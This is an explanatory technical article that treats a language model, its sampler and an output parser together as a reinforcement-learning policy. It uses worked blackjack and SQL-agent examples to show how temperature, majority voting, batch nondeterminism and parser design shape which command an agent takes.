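# Chain-of-Thought Prompting as a Policy: How Sampled Reasoning and a Parser Choose Actions

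## What chain-of-thought prompting, policies and parsers are

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. When the answer is an action, such as a move in a game, a web search or a change to a file, a second program called the parser has to find the action in the text and carry it out. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from rewards, a policy is any rule that gives each situation a probability distribution over actions. A language model, a prompt, a sampling procedure and a parser together form a policy. The model alone is not a policy, at least for a card game, because it produces text and the game accepts only moves.

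### Sampling, and reasoning on request

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has between 32,000 and 128,000 entries, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A sampling procedure draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until a special token marks the end. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "I went to the", which could continue with "market" or "beach". Each draw affects all later draws, so two runs from the same prompt can differ at one word and end quite differently.

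Temperature controls how widely the draws spread. The sampler divides the model's raw scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, the first rises to about 0.94 at T = 0.5 and falls to about 0.67 at T = 2. Near zero, the sampler always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Outputs can still vary in practice. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) note in *Belief-State Engine* that commercial chat interfaces add some randomness even at temperature zero.

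Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In most of their arithmetic tests, the prompt contained eight worked problems, each with a question, reasoning and an answer, followed by a new question. In one worked problem, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the solution spells out that two cans make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. One new question asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The same model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 when the examples included reasoning.

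In 2022 the gains from chain-of-thought prompting appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the technique more than doubled the performance of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Wei and colleagues also tested which part of the technique helped. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or gave the reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning. The order matters for any system that acts on text, because sampling runs from left to right and reasoning can only alter the probabilities of an answer that follows it.

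These experiments used greedy decoding, so each prompt led to a single chain of thought. Follow-up work sampled many chains for the same question and took the most common answer. This improved results further and made random sampling part of the method.

### Policies, and one turn of blackjack

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the standard setup, in which an agent acts on an environment, receives observations, and tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards. The situation, s, is whatever the agent's choice depends on. For a language model, this is the prompt, including any history it contains. The policy, π(a|s), is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action, and the return, R, is the sum of the rewards over one episode, such as one complete card game.

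For a language model, the word "action" can mean two things. It can mean a single token, in which case the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that the model is already a policy in this sense, since its next-token probabilities are what a policy has to supply. "Action" can also mean the move that the surrounding program executes, which is all the environment responds to. It is useful to call this move a "command", because training methods work on tokens and the two are easy to confuse.

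Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent whose blackjack game shows the whole cycle. The agent uses a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The model receives a picture of the player's cards and the dealer's two cards, one of them face down. The accompanying prompt lists the options "stand" and "hit" and asks for a reply in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. The "thoughts" field comes before the "action" field.

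Suppose the player holds a ten and a six and the dealer shows a nine. The model might write in the thoughts field that the total is 16, that the dealer probably has a strong hand and that another card is worth the risk. It then writes "hit" in the action field. The full output is the text y, and the part before the command is the reasoning text z. A short function, the parser f, searches y for the word "action" followed by a move, finds "hit" and passes it to the game as the command a. The game deals a card, the program takes a new picture, and the next turn begins.

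If the player stands or goes over 21, the game ends with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The reward on every earlier turn is 0. In one of the paper's illustrations, the agent hits and reaches exactly 21 but gets no reward, because the game is not yet over. The return of an episode is therefore its last reward, which comes after several turns of reasoning.

A second run on the same cards could produce different reasoning and end in "stand". The agent's probability of hitting is the total probability of all the texts that the parser reads as "hit". The totals for each move form the command distribution. The parser's handling of bad output also affects this distribution. For example, when the action field is missing, the parsing function from Zhai and colleagues picks a legal move at random.

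Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that well-known language-model agents all have this form, whether or not their designers describe them that way. A program writes the history as a prompt, a model with a given temperature and sampling rule continues it, and a parser returns an action or reports that it found none. On their account, chain-of-thought prompting changes how the history goes in and how the action comes out. The whole system is still a map from histories to probabilities over actions.

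### How reasoning came to be joined to action

One of the example prompts in Wei and colleagues' paper already contained commands. It includes a request for something that is not a fruit, an explanation that an energy bar would do, and a plan with steps such as find(energy bar) and pick(energy bar). However, the model writes the whole plan at once, so the result of an early step cannot affect a later one.

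*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) put the model in a loop with its environment and enlarged the set of actions from A, the set of commands, to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An action from A goes to the environment, which returns an observation. An action from L, called a "thought", doesn't affect the environment and only adds to the context that the model reads next. For question answering, the commands were search, lookup and finish, on a simple Wikipedia interface, and a thought came before every command. In ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, thoughts were occasional, and the model determined when they occurred.

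The evidence for the combination was mixed. With one or two examples in the prompt, ReAct beat imitation and reinforcement learning methods on ALFWorld by 34 percentage points. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several Wikipedia passages, it answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for the same agent without thoughts and 29.4% for chain-of-thought prompting without searches. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) objects that the examples in the prompts came from the same class of problem as the test, a decision that Yao and colleagues did not explain. This weakens the ALFWorld result as evidence that thoughts help in general.

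The critique also notes that, in practice, the agent issues a "think" action and gets the reply "OK". The reply is always the same, so it carries no information and the formal definition still holds. But this shows that the surrounding program determines what counts as thinking and what counts as acting. In the household game a thought takes its own step, whereas the blackjack agent puts reasoning and command into one output text. In both cases only the command changes anything outside the model's context.

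Sumers and colleagues connected such agents with production systems, a much older kind of program consisting of rules, each with a condition and an action. One rule in their thermostat example, taken from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*, turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. The earliest production systems rewrote strings, with rules of the form XYZ → XWZ. A language model similarly turns a prompt X into X followed by a continuation Y, but many continuations are possible and each has a probability. Sumers and colleagues therefore call language models probabilistic production systems.

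The analogy is most useful for understanding the rest of the agent. A production system needs a control procedure to select and apply its rules, and in a language agent ordinary program code does this. Sumers and colleagues count both the prompt templates and the parsers as part of that code. They class reasoning as an internal action, which updates the agent's working memory, and distinguish it from external actions, which interact with the environment. The analogy is limited because a language model's "rules" lie in billions of parameters that nobody can read the way anyone can read the thermostat's rules. The model also outputs a string that may not name an action, whereas each of the thermostat's rules names its action outright.

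ReAct relied mainly on a model with fixed parameters and a few handwritten examples. Zhai and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to adjust a model based on the consequences of its commands, with reasoning the model had generated itself. Training raised the success rate at blackjack from 23.1% to a peak of 40.2%, and on a simpler task, moving a number towards a target, from 24.8% to 89.4%. Without the reasoning text, the success rate reached only 26.9% on the number task but 40.4% at blackjack, so the value of reasoning depended heavily on the task.

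The Chinese company DeepSeek applied the same idea to mathematics and programming in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025. In Murphy's description, the model writes a variable number of tokens before its answer, and the reward depends only on the answer. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models probably follow similar principles, though OpenAI has not published the details. Researchers disagree about how much of the reasoning such training creates, but Murphy reports a general consensus that the underlying model's training data already contained reasoning of this kind, and that reinforcement learning brings it out or amplifies it.

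### Reasoning models and tool calls in 2026

Leading models now reason without being asked. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Function calling*, covers GPT-6 Astra and other recent models and treats reasoning as a built-in feature; its sample code for GPT-5.6 Terra turns the feature off. The guide also cautions that adding examples may hurt the performance of reasoning models, although in 2022 chain-of-thought prompting consisted entirely of adding examples.

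Models also often return commands separately from the rest of the text. The developer's application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, each with a name and a schema that formally describes the arguments it takes. If the prompt is a question about the weather in Paris, the response may contain a tool call with an identifier, the name get_weather and the argument "Paris". The application runs the function and sends back the result under the same identifier, and the model then answers or calls another tool. If a reasoning model also returns reasoning items with the call, the application must send those back too, so the reasoning from one turn becomes part of the situation in the next.

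Anthropic's interface for its Claude models works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the response contains a "tool_use" block with an identifier, a name and an input, and the application replies with a "tool_result" block, which can flag an error. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* describes an earlier format that left more of this work to developers. Claude had to write a block of XML, a notation with labelled tags, in its ordinary output, and the developer supplied the closing tag as a stop signal so that the model wrote nothing after the call.

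A parser is still needed when tool calls have a separate channel, because the model produces only tokens. OpenAI explains that the tool definitions go into the system message, the block of instructions that accompanies a prompt, in a syntax the model learned in training. Software on the company's side must then sort the model's tokens into reasoning, messages and calls. The developer's program parses the calls further, decoding the arguments from a JSON string and looking up the function by name. One of OpenAI's samples raises an error when no function has that name. OpenAI also advises developers to expect several calls in a single response, or none, so the blackjack agent's one command per text is a simple case.

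AI labs now do part of this parsing themselves. OpenAI offers a strict mode in which the arguments follow the developer's schema, if the schema and the request meet certain conditions. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, where the model can search, read the results and search again without involving the developer's application, so the developer doesn't see the step from text to action. A correctly formatted command can still make no sense. In its guide, OpenAI advises against defining a light switch with separate true-or-false arguments for "on" and "off", because a well-formed call could set both to true.

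## The prompt, the sampler and the parser as one decision rule

The blackjack agent's distribution over commands depends on every text the model could write, not only the most likely one. A formula for this distribution shows how the prompt, the sampler and the parser each affect it.

### From texts to commands

The probability of an output text y with tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_L is the product of its token probabilities:

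p(y|s) = p(y₁|s) × p(y₂|s, y₁) × … × p(y_L|s, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)

These are the probabilities after the sampler has applied its temperature and any cut-offs. The parser f involves no chance. It maps each text either to one command or to a parse failure, so every text belongs to exactly one group, and the probability of a command is the total for its group:

π(a|s) = Σ p(y|s), summed over all y with f(y) = a

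Parse failures have their own total probability, and all the totals sum to one. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) use the same structure and write the action as Parse(output). The prompt enters the formula through s, the sampler through p and the parser through f. A developer who edits the parser to accept "HIT" as well as "hit" therefore changes the policy without changing the model's parameters.

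Because the reasoning text z comes before the command, we can also group the outputs by their reasoning:

π(a|s) = Σ p(z|s) × π(a|s, z), summed over all z

Here π(a|s, z) is the probability of command a once the model has written z. The command distribution is thus a mixture, a weighted average with one component for each reasoning text. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) starts from this sum and treats the reasoning as a latent variable, a quantity that affects the answer but is missing from the training data. In the paper's main version, z already contains a closing sentence such as "The answer is (a)", so a function with the value 0 or 1 indicates whether z gives a particular answer.

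*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) treats sampling the reasoning and sampling the answer as separate steps, and distinguishes the resulting distribution over answers from the model's probability of giving the same answer without reasoning first. The two can differ widely, so the probability of "hit" immediately after the prompt is a poor guide to how often a reasoning agent hits. Rama, Mei and Zhang (2025), in *Cerebrum (AIOS SDK)*, give a simpler sum in which each reasoning step depends only on the previous one. This is an approximation, since a language model conditions on everything it has written so far.

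### Three ways to think about a sixteen

Suppose the agent can write only three reasoning texts for the earlier hand of 16 against a nine. It writes in text A that another card could take the total over 21, in text B that the dealer probably has a strong hand, and in text C that 16 seldom wins. After B or C, the model sometimes garbles the action field, so the parser finds no move.

| Reasoning text | Probability | Stand | Hit | Unreadable |
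|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Command distribution | | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

The entry for "hit" is 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.52. So "hit" is the most probable command, because it is likely after both B and C. However, A is the most probable reasoning text, and A followed by "stand" is the most probable complete output, at 0.36. Predicting the agent's move from that output alone would give "stand", the less probable command.

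### Estimating the command distribution

A real agent can produce far too many texts to list. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ texts of 20 tokens, and reasoning is often thousands of tokens long. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) describes maximizing such a sum directly as generally intractable, and both that paper and Phan and colleagues use sampling instead.

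We can also use sampling to measure an agent's policy, by running the model N times from the same situation and parsing each output without executing it. The fraction of outputs that parse to action a is an unbiased estimate of π(a|s), with standard error √(π(a|s)(1 − π(a|s))/N). For "hit" in the example, the standard error is 0.05 with 100 samples and 0.005 with 10,000. Showing that "hit" is more common than "stand" takes roughly 370 samples, if we require the gap of 0.10 to be twice its standard error.

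Rare commands are harder to measure by sampling. If an agent deletes a file in one run out of a thousand, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 samples will contain no deletion. When a command never appears in N samples, the usual 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/N.

Access to the model's token probabilities makes the estimate more precise. For each sampled reasoning text, one can record the probability of "hit" instead of drawing a move, and then average these probabilities. In the example, this reduces the standard error at 100 samples from 0.050 to 0.034. The remaining error comes from sampling the reasoning texts.

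### Temperature acts on tokens

People often lower the temperature to make an agent more predictable. Hydari and Iqbal give a customer-support example in which the next token is one of four commands. At temperature 1, looking up the order has probability 0.637, escalating the case 0.202, asking for clarification 0.142 and denying the request 0.019. The lookup's probability rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at temperature 2. The ranking of the four commands never changes, because each token is a complete command.

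When reasoning comes before the command, temperature can change how the commands rank by probability. Suppose that in the blackjack example one token determines which reasoning text follows and another determines the command. The table compares the actual effect of temperature with the effect it would have if the sampler could apply it directly to the command distribution.

| Temperature | Stand (applied to tokens) | Hit (applied to tokens) | Stand (applied to commands) | Hit (applied to commands) |
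|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.520 | 0.420 | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 0.466 | 0.526 | 0.392 | 0.600 |
| 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.298 | 0.701 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A low temperature favours text A at the first token where the texts differ, before the probabilities of B and C can add up. The agent becomes predictable, but it settles on the move it made less often at higher temperatures. Greedy decoding also doesn't always find the most probable whole text, because it takes the most probable token at each step, and a probable first token can lead to improbable continuations.

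Cut-offs can remove commands altogether. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 in the customer-support example, the sampler keeps three of the four options, so the agent never denies a request.

### A vote is a different policy

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) replaced the single greedy answer with a vote. They sampled 40 outputs per question, used a parser to take the first number after "The answer is" in each, and chose the most common result. This raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Phan and colleagues interpret the method as a Monte Carlo estimate (one based on random samples) of the most likely answer under the mixture. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) includes the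 parser in its formula for the vote, which selects the answer a that satisfies Extract(y) = a for the largest number of sampled outputs y.

In the blackjack example, if the vote ignores unreadable outputs, the probability that a readable sample is "hit" is 0.52/0.94, or about 0.553. The probability of a majority for "hit" is then about 0.60 with five readable samples, 0.70 with 25 and 0.86 with 101. It approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, whereas greedy decoding with the same model, prompt and parser always stands. A complete description of an agent therefore needs to include the number of votes and the rule for ties.

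Voting makes the most probable answer even more likely to be selected. If the better of two moves has probability 0.4, a majority vote over five samples selects it only 32% of the time. The gain on GSM8K suggests that the correct answer was often the most common one even where greedy decoding missed it. Wang and colleagues explain this by supposing that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. A weak model's most common answer is less often correct, so voting helps it less. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to 7.3%.

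Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its text. This gave 59.9% accuracy on GSM8K, or 74.1% when they adjusted the probabilities for length, and neither beat the plain count. They found that the adjusted probabilities were all similar, so weighting by them barely changes the vote. Weighting by the raw probabilities counts probability twice, because more probable texts already appear more often in the sample. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) nevertheless scores sampled reasoning and answers by length-adjusted likelihood and takes the highest-scoring answer, which defines another policy.

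Agents can also choose actions by vote. In Gimenes, Cao and colleagues' *ARIES* (2025), one model repeatedly chooses what another should do next, such as splitting a problem, solving a part or refining a solution. Its choices varied a great deal between calls in the same state, so the system queries it several times and executes the most frequent proposal. Because each action changes the state, the system has to vote before every action, which multiplies the number of model calls. If the agent keeps its reasoning in its history, the designer also has to decide which of the sampled reasoning texts to keep.

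Voting works poorly for some tasks. Two search queries with the same meaning but different wording split the vote, and Wang and colleagues restrict their method to tasks with a fixed set of answers unless there is a good way to measure agreement between answers. In rock-paper-scissors, a player should be unpredictable, but voting turns a slight preference for rock into a predictable choice that an opponent can exploit.

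### Different texts, same command

Hydari and Iqbal distinguish variation in wording from variation in action. Two long, differently worded explanations that end in the same refund are equivalent for the business. A database query for customers whose status is "active" looks much like one for "active" or "pending" customers, but the two return different records. Similarity between texts is therefore an unreliable measure of similarity between policies.

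Two agents can also write different texts and still have the same command distribution. Suppose a second blackjack agent always writes the same sentence of reasoning, then stands with probability 0.42, hits with probability 0.52 and produces unreadable output with probability 0.06. In this situation, it has the same chance of giving each command as the agent with three reasoning texts, and voting over either agent's outputs gives the same distribution of results. But at temperature zero, the second agent hits and the first stands. Their command distributions may also differ on the next turn if their reasoning stays in the prompt, because they are then in different situations.

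### Why temperature zero can still vary

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the same scores always yield the same token, but the scores can differ slightly from run to run.

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect a sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Model servers process requests in batches, and the routines that run on the chips, called kernels, add numbers in an order that depends on the size of the batch, which in turn depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the resulting differences pass through the model's layers and on to later tokens, and can eventually alter the text even when all sampling settings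 are fixed.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

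Researchers disagree about the cause. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the varying order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab counters that the usual kernels give identical results whenever the inputs and the batch are identical, so thread timing cannot be the explanation. Later measurements by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, support this. They ran each text alone twice and found no changes. When they ran the same texts in batches of 32, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the two leading tokens had almost the same score.

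Even a 0.19% rate of changed tokens matters in long reasoning, because one changed token alters the context for all the later ones. If changes were independent at that rate, about 43% of 300-token outputs and 85% of 1,000-token outputs would contain at least one. Yuan and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Across the 12 setups, a small DeepSeek reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in the common 16-bit format BF16 and zero in the 32-bit format FP32. AIME has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points.

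From the user's side, a greedy agent on a busy server still has a probability distribution over texts. If b stands for the server's conditions, such as the batch size, then

π(a|s) = Σ P(b) × π_b(a|s), summed over all b

At temperature zero, each π_b gives all its probability to one command, but the average over b can divide it among several. How much it does so depends on whether differences in wording change the command. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero. On a task about humorous edits of film and band names, GPT-4o did not produce ten identical texts for any question, but all ten parsed answers agreed for 95.2% of the questions. On college mathematics, the ten texts again never all matched, and the answers agreed for only 50% of the questions. Agreement tended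 to be lower when outputs were longer. These are old models, and the prompts did not ask for a chain of thought.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that in data-processing tasks, 1% to 7% of outputs differed as strings, but a language model acting as judge classified the results as the same more than 99% of the time. Most parsers are stricter than such a judge, so the 99% figure probably overstates the consistency of a system that has to extract an exact command.

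*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that above temperature zero, the same rounding differences change the probabilities from which the sampler draws. The random draws are easier to control. Hydari and Iqbal note that computers draw from a pseudo-random generator, which repeats its sequence when it starts from the same seed. With a fixed seed and fixed numerical conditions, a sampled run can therefore be exactly repeatable, while a greedy run on a shared server may not be.

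Removing the numerical variation makes inference slower or less accurate. In one test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens in FP32, but it required roughly twice the memory and computation. They also trained models to avoid near-ties, which cut the share of outputs that depended on the batch from 53.8% to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving frameworks have begun to adopt batch-invariant kernels. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues for variability over deterministic inference. But batch-invariant kernels fix only the probabilities, so a sampler can still draw varied texts from them.

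### Where to draw the line around the action

The formulas so far treat the command as the action. One could instead treat each token or each whole output text as an action. This choice doesn't change how the agent behaves, but it makes some quantities easier to calculate and others harder.

If a token is an action, the model gives the probability of every action directly, which is convenient for training. But episodes become long. Ten turns of 1,000 tokens make 10,000 actions, almost none of which change the game, and the reward may come only at the end. This length also makes discounting awkward, because many reinforcement learning methods multiply a reward by a factor γ, slightly below one, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99 per token, 1,000 tokens of reasoning shrink a later reward to about 0.00004 of its value. If the same γ is applied per command instead, the reasoning adds no discount.

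Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, analyse a version in which the agent chooses at each step between a thought and an environment action. A thought changes only an internal "thought state" and earns no reward. They prove that an optimal policy never thinks, because k thoughts multiply the eventual reward by γᵏ and taking the resulting action at once would be better. Thinking can still emerge during training, while the policy is imperfect, if a thought takes the agent to a thought state from which its current policy earns more.

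To check this condition, the experimenters had 11 language models add five four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B answered 5% of the problems correctly when given only the numbers and 96% when the prompt also contained the intermediate sums. All the other models also improved. Because the experimenters supplied those sums, the test shows that a good thought state helps, but not how often a model reaches one on its own. The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative. In blackjack, a loss is worth −1, so an agent that discounts future rewards and expects to lose would gain by thinking forever.

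Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, search through ReAct's combined set of thoughts and commands. Their program samples several continuations from a state, scores them and returns to the more promising ones. Because thoughts and commands are in one set, a single search procedure can handle both. To go back, the program restores an earlier prompt, but the environment must also be returned to its earlier state. The method is therefore limited to tasks where the agent can undo its steps, so it can't be used for tasks such as sending an email.

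If the whole output text is the action, each turn is a single decision, and the text's probability is still exactly the product of its token probabilities. But every rewording is then a new action, so the agent may never repeat one. Experience with one text therefore gives no direct information about another that leads to the same move, and counting votes among sampled texts is pointless.

Parsed commands are the most natural unit for comparing agents. Blackjack has two commands, and the moves of a language model, a person or a printed table of recommended moves can all be expressed with them. However, when actions are defined this way, π(a|s) can no longer be computed exactly and has to be estimated from samples.

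The parser can belong to either side of the boundary. Hydari and Iqbal put it inside the agent, so that the environment receives a finished action. Alternatively, the text itself can be the action and the parser part of the environment, which then responds to y as the original game would respond to f(y). If Q(s, a) is the expected return after command a, with parse failure counted as one possible value of a, both descriptions give the same expected return:

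Σ p(y|s) × Q(s, f(y)), summed over all y = Σ π(a|s) × Q(s, a), summed over all a

The equality holds only if the rest of the text does not affect later turns. When the reasoning stays in the history, Q depends on the full text y, so a description that uses only the commands loses information.

If the parser is part of the agent, a parsing bug counts as the agent's mistake and every agent faces the same environment, which suits evaluations of complete products. If the parser is part of the environment, the policy is p(y|s), whose probabilities are exact. A parsing bug is then a feature of the environment that training can adapt the model to, so the trained model may do worse with another parser. For diagnosing faults, Hydari and Iqbal treat parsing and orchestration, including retries and timeouts, as their own layer and recommend logging the raw output and the parsed action separately.

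Hanna and Corrado's distinction between thinking and acting also depends on the parser. In their account of prompted reasoning, the thought state is the text that the parser discards. If a developer replaces a parser that reads the action field with one that searches the entire output for the word "hit", a sentence in which the model considers hitting but decides against it becomes a command to hit.

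## How text becomes a command, and what happens when it does not

The blackjack agent's parser uses one of several common designs, and whether a text parses as a valid command can depend on the design.

### Parser designs

The table gives a short example of each common design, with "stand" and "hit" as the permitted moves.

| Parser | Output text | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern search | The dealer looks strong. Action: hit | hit |
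| Named field | {"thoughts": "16 seldom wins", "action": "hit"} | hit |
| Tool-call tags | An opening tag, {"name": "hit", "arguments": {}}, a closing tag | hit |
| Nearest permitted action | hit me again | hit |
| Second model as reader | Another card, please. | hit |

A pattern search scans the text for a fixed arrangement of characters, usually written as a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. For blackjack, the pattern might be the word "action", then any spaces or punctuation, then "stand" or "hit". The program returns the move and ignores everything else. The same method works for longer commands. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) had models answer questions by querying a database in SQL, the standard language for such queries. The prompt requires the phrase "Action: Operation", followed by a SQL code block. The program looks for that exact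 phrase, runs the first block and sends back the result. If an output matches neither this pattern nor the one for final answers, the task fails at once.

With JSON or XML, the program decodes the whole structure and then looks up a field by name. Reasoning and command are in separate fields, so the program is less likely to confuse them. But one wrong quotation mark can make all of it unreadable. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, including a card game in which teams of fish fight each other. In this game, the model had to return a JSON object naming a fish, a type of attack and a target. The sample in the prompt has single quotation marks around the field names, but standard JSON requires double ones, so a strict decoder would reject an output that copied the sample exactly.

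A parser for tool calls looks for tags that the model learned in training and decodes the text between them. Formats vary, and *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines test tasks that use three of them: function calls in square brackets, JSON between tags, and labelled lines in the style of ReAct. A request for the weather in Paris might be [get_weather(city="Paris")] in the first format and {"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Paris"}}, between tags, in the second. Both make the same call, but a parser written only for one format finds nothing in the other. The benchmark also draws on bug reports from widely used agent software, including one in which the LangChain library dropped a tool call because a model server returned malformed JSON.

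Some programs match free text to the nearest permitted action. AgentBench's household tasks give the model a list of actions at every turn. When the output has the wrong format, the program executes the listed action most similar to it, as measured by BLEU, a score from machine translation research that counts shared words and word sequences. This always produces a permitted action, but shared words are a weak guide to meaning. For example, "Do not open cabinet 2" contains all of "open cabinet 2", the action it forbids. "Open the second cabinet" shares the words "open" and "cabinet" with both "open cabinet 1" and "open cabinet 2", so the program's rule for ties decides which cabinet the agent opens.

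A second language model can interpret wording that matches no predefined pattern. In AgentBench's lateral thinking puzzles, the tested model asks questions to work out the story behind a strange event. GPT-3.5-turbo acts as host, receiving each question with the hidden solution and answering "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". Further prompts turn the answered questions into statements and check them against the key points of the solution. Liu and colleagues compared these judgements with human ones and found the automatic judgements sometimes more lenient, especially towards open models.

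A reader of this kind also brings chance into the parsing. If r(a|y) is the probability that it returns command a for text y, the command distribution becomes

π(a|s) = Σ p(y|s) × r(a|y), summed over all y

For an ordinary parser, r is always 0 or 1, which gives the formula from the previous section. If a second model reads the text instead, its prompt and temperature also become part of the agent's policy.

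### Which match counts, and how exact it must be

A model often mentions several options while reasoning, so the pattern a parser searches for can occur more than once. Suppose the model writes, "Action: stand would be safer, but 16 seldom wins. Action: hit." A parser that takes the first match returns "stand", and one that takes the last match returns "hit". The last match is correct here because the model reached its decision at the end.

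However, models sometimes keep writing after their command, inventing the game's reply and then their own next move. In "Action: hit. The card is a four. Action: stand", the first match is the real command, and the second responds to a card the model invented. A stop signal, like the closing tag in Anthropic's earlier tool format, prevents this, but it does not help when the reasoning quotes a command before the real one.

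Zheng and colleagues' program always runs the first block of SQL, so if a model drafts a query and then writes a corrected version below it, the program runs the draft. A stricter parser could reject any text with two different matches, which would turn some misread commands into parse failures.

Parsers also differ in how exact a match has to be. The table applies three rules to the same four texts.

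| Output text | Exact JSON field | "Action" then a move, in any case | The word "hit" anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| {"action": "hit"} | hit | hit | hit |
| Action: HIT | none | hit | hit |
| Another card is worth the risk. | none | none | none |
| I would hit on 12, but not on 16. | none | none | hit |

A more lenient rule recovers some commands that a strict one misses, but it also finds commands where there are none, as in the last row. Which is better depends on the consequences of each mistake. A parse failure in blackjack may require one more call to the model, whereas a misread command in a file system may delete the wrong folder.

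A more lenient parser would have rescued some published failures but not others. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the agent wrote correct SQL to record a credit-card payment of 75 for member 102 but left out the code block, and the task failed. A parser that accepted bare SQL would have read the command correctly. In an AgentBench example, GPT-4 had to change the capacity listed for the Princeton Tigers team to 45,000. Its output lacked the "Action" label, and its code block held only a template with placeholders such as "table_name" and "column1", so running the block would have produced an error.

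It can be hard to tell afterwards why a text failed. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the agent had to delete records of lost or light packages. It put two SQL statements in one block, although the prompt allowed only one, and the paper attributes the failure to this. But in the printed transcript, the database returns an empty list for that block, which the prompt defines as a sign of success. In its next message, the agent announces an answer without the required "Final Answer" line, so the program may have rejected that message instead.

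### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure is an output from which the parser can't read a command, either because the format is broken or because the output contains no command. Zhou and colleagues replaced the result of a model's first tool call with an error message, such as a timeout, and then checked whether the model's next output contained the right call. One model with three billion parameters failed 808 times. In 380 of these cases (47.0%) it wrote only text, so a better parser would not have helped. In these outputs, the model often said that the tool seemed to have failed and suggested trying again later.

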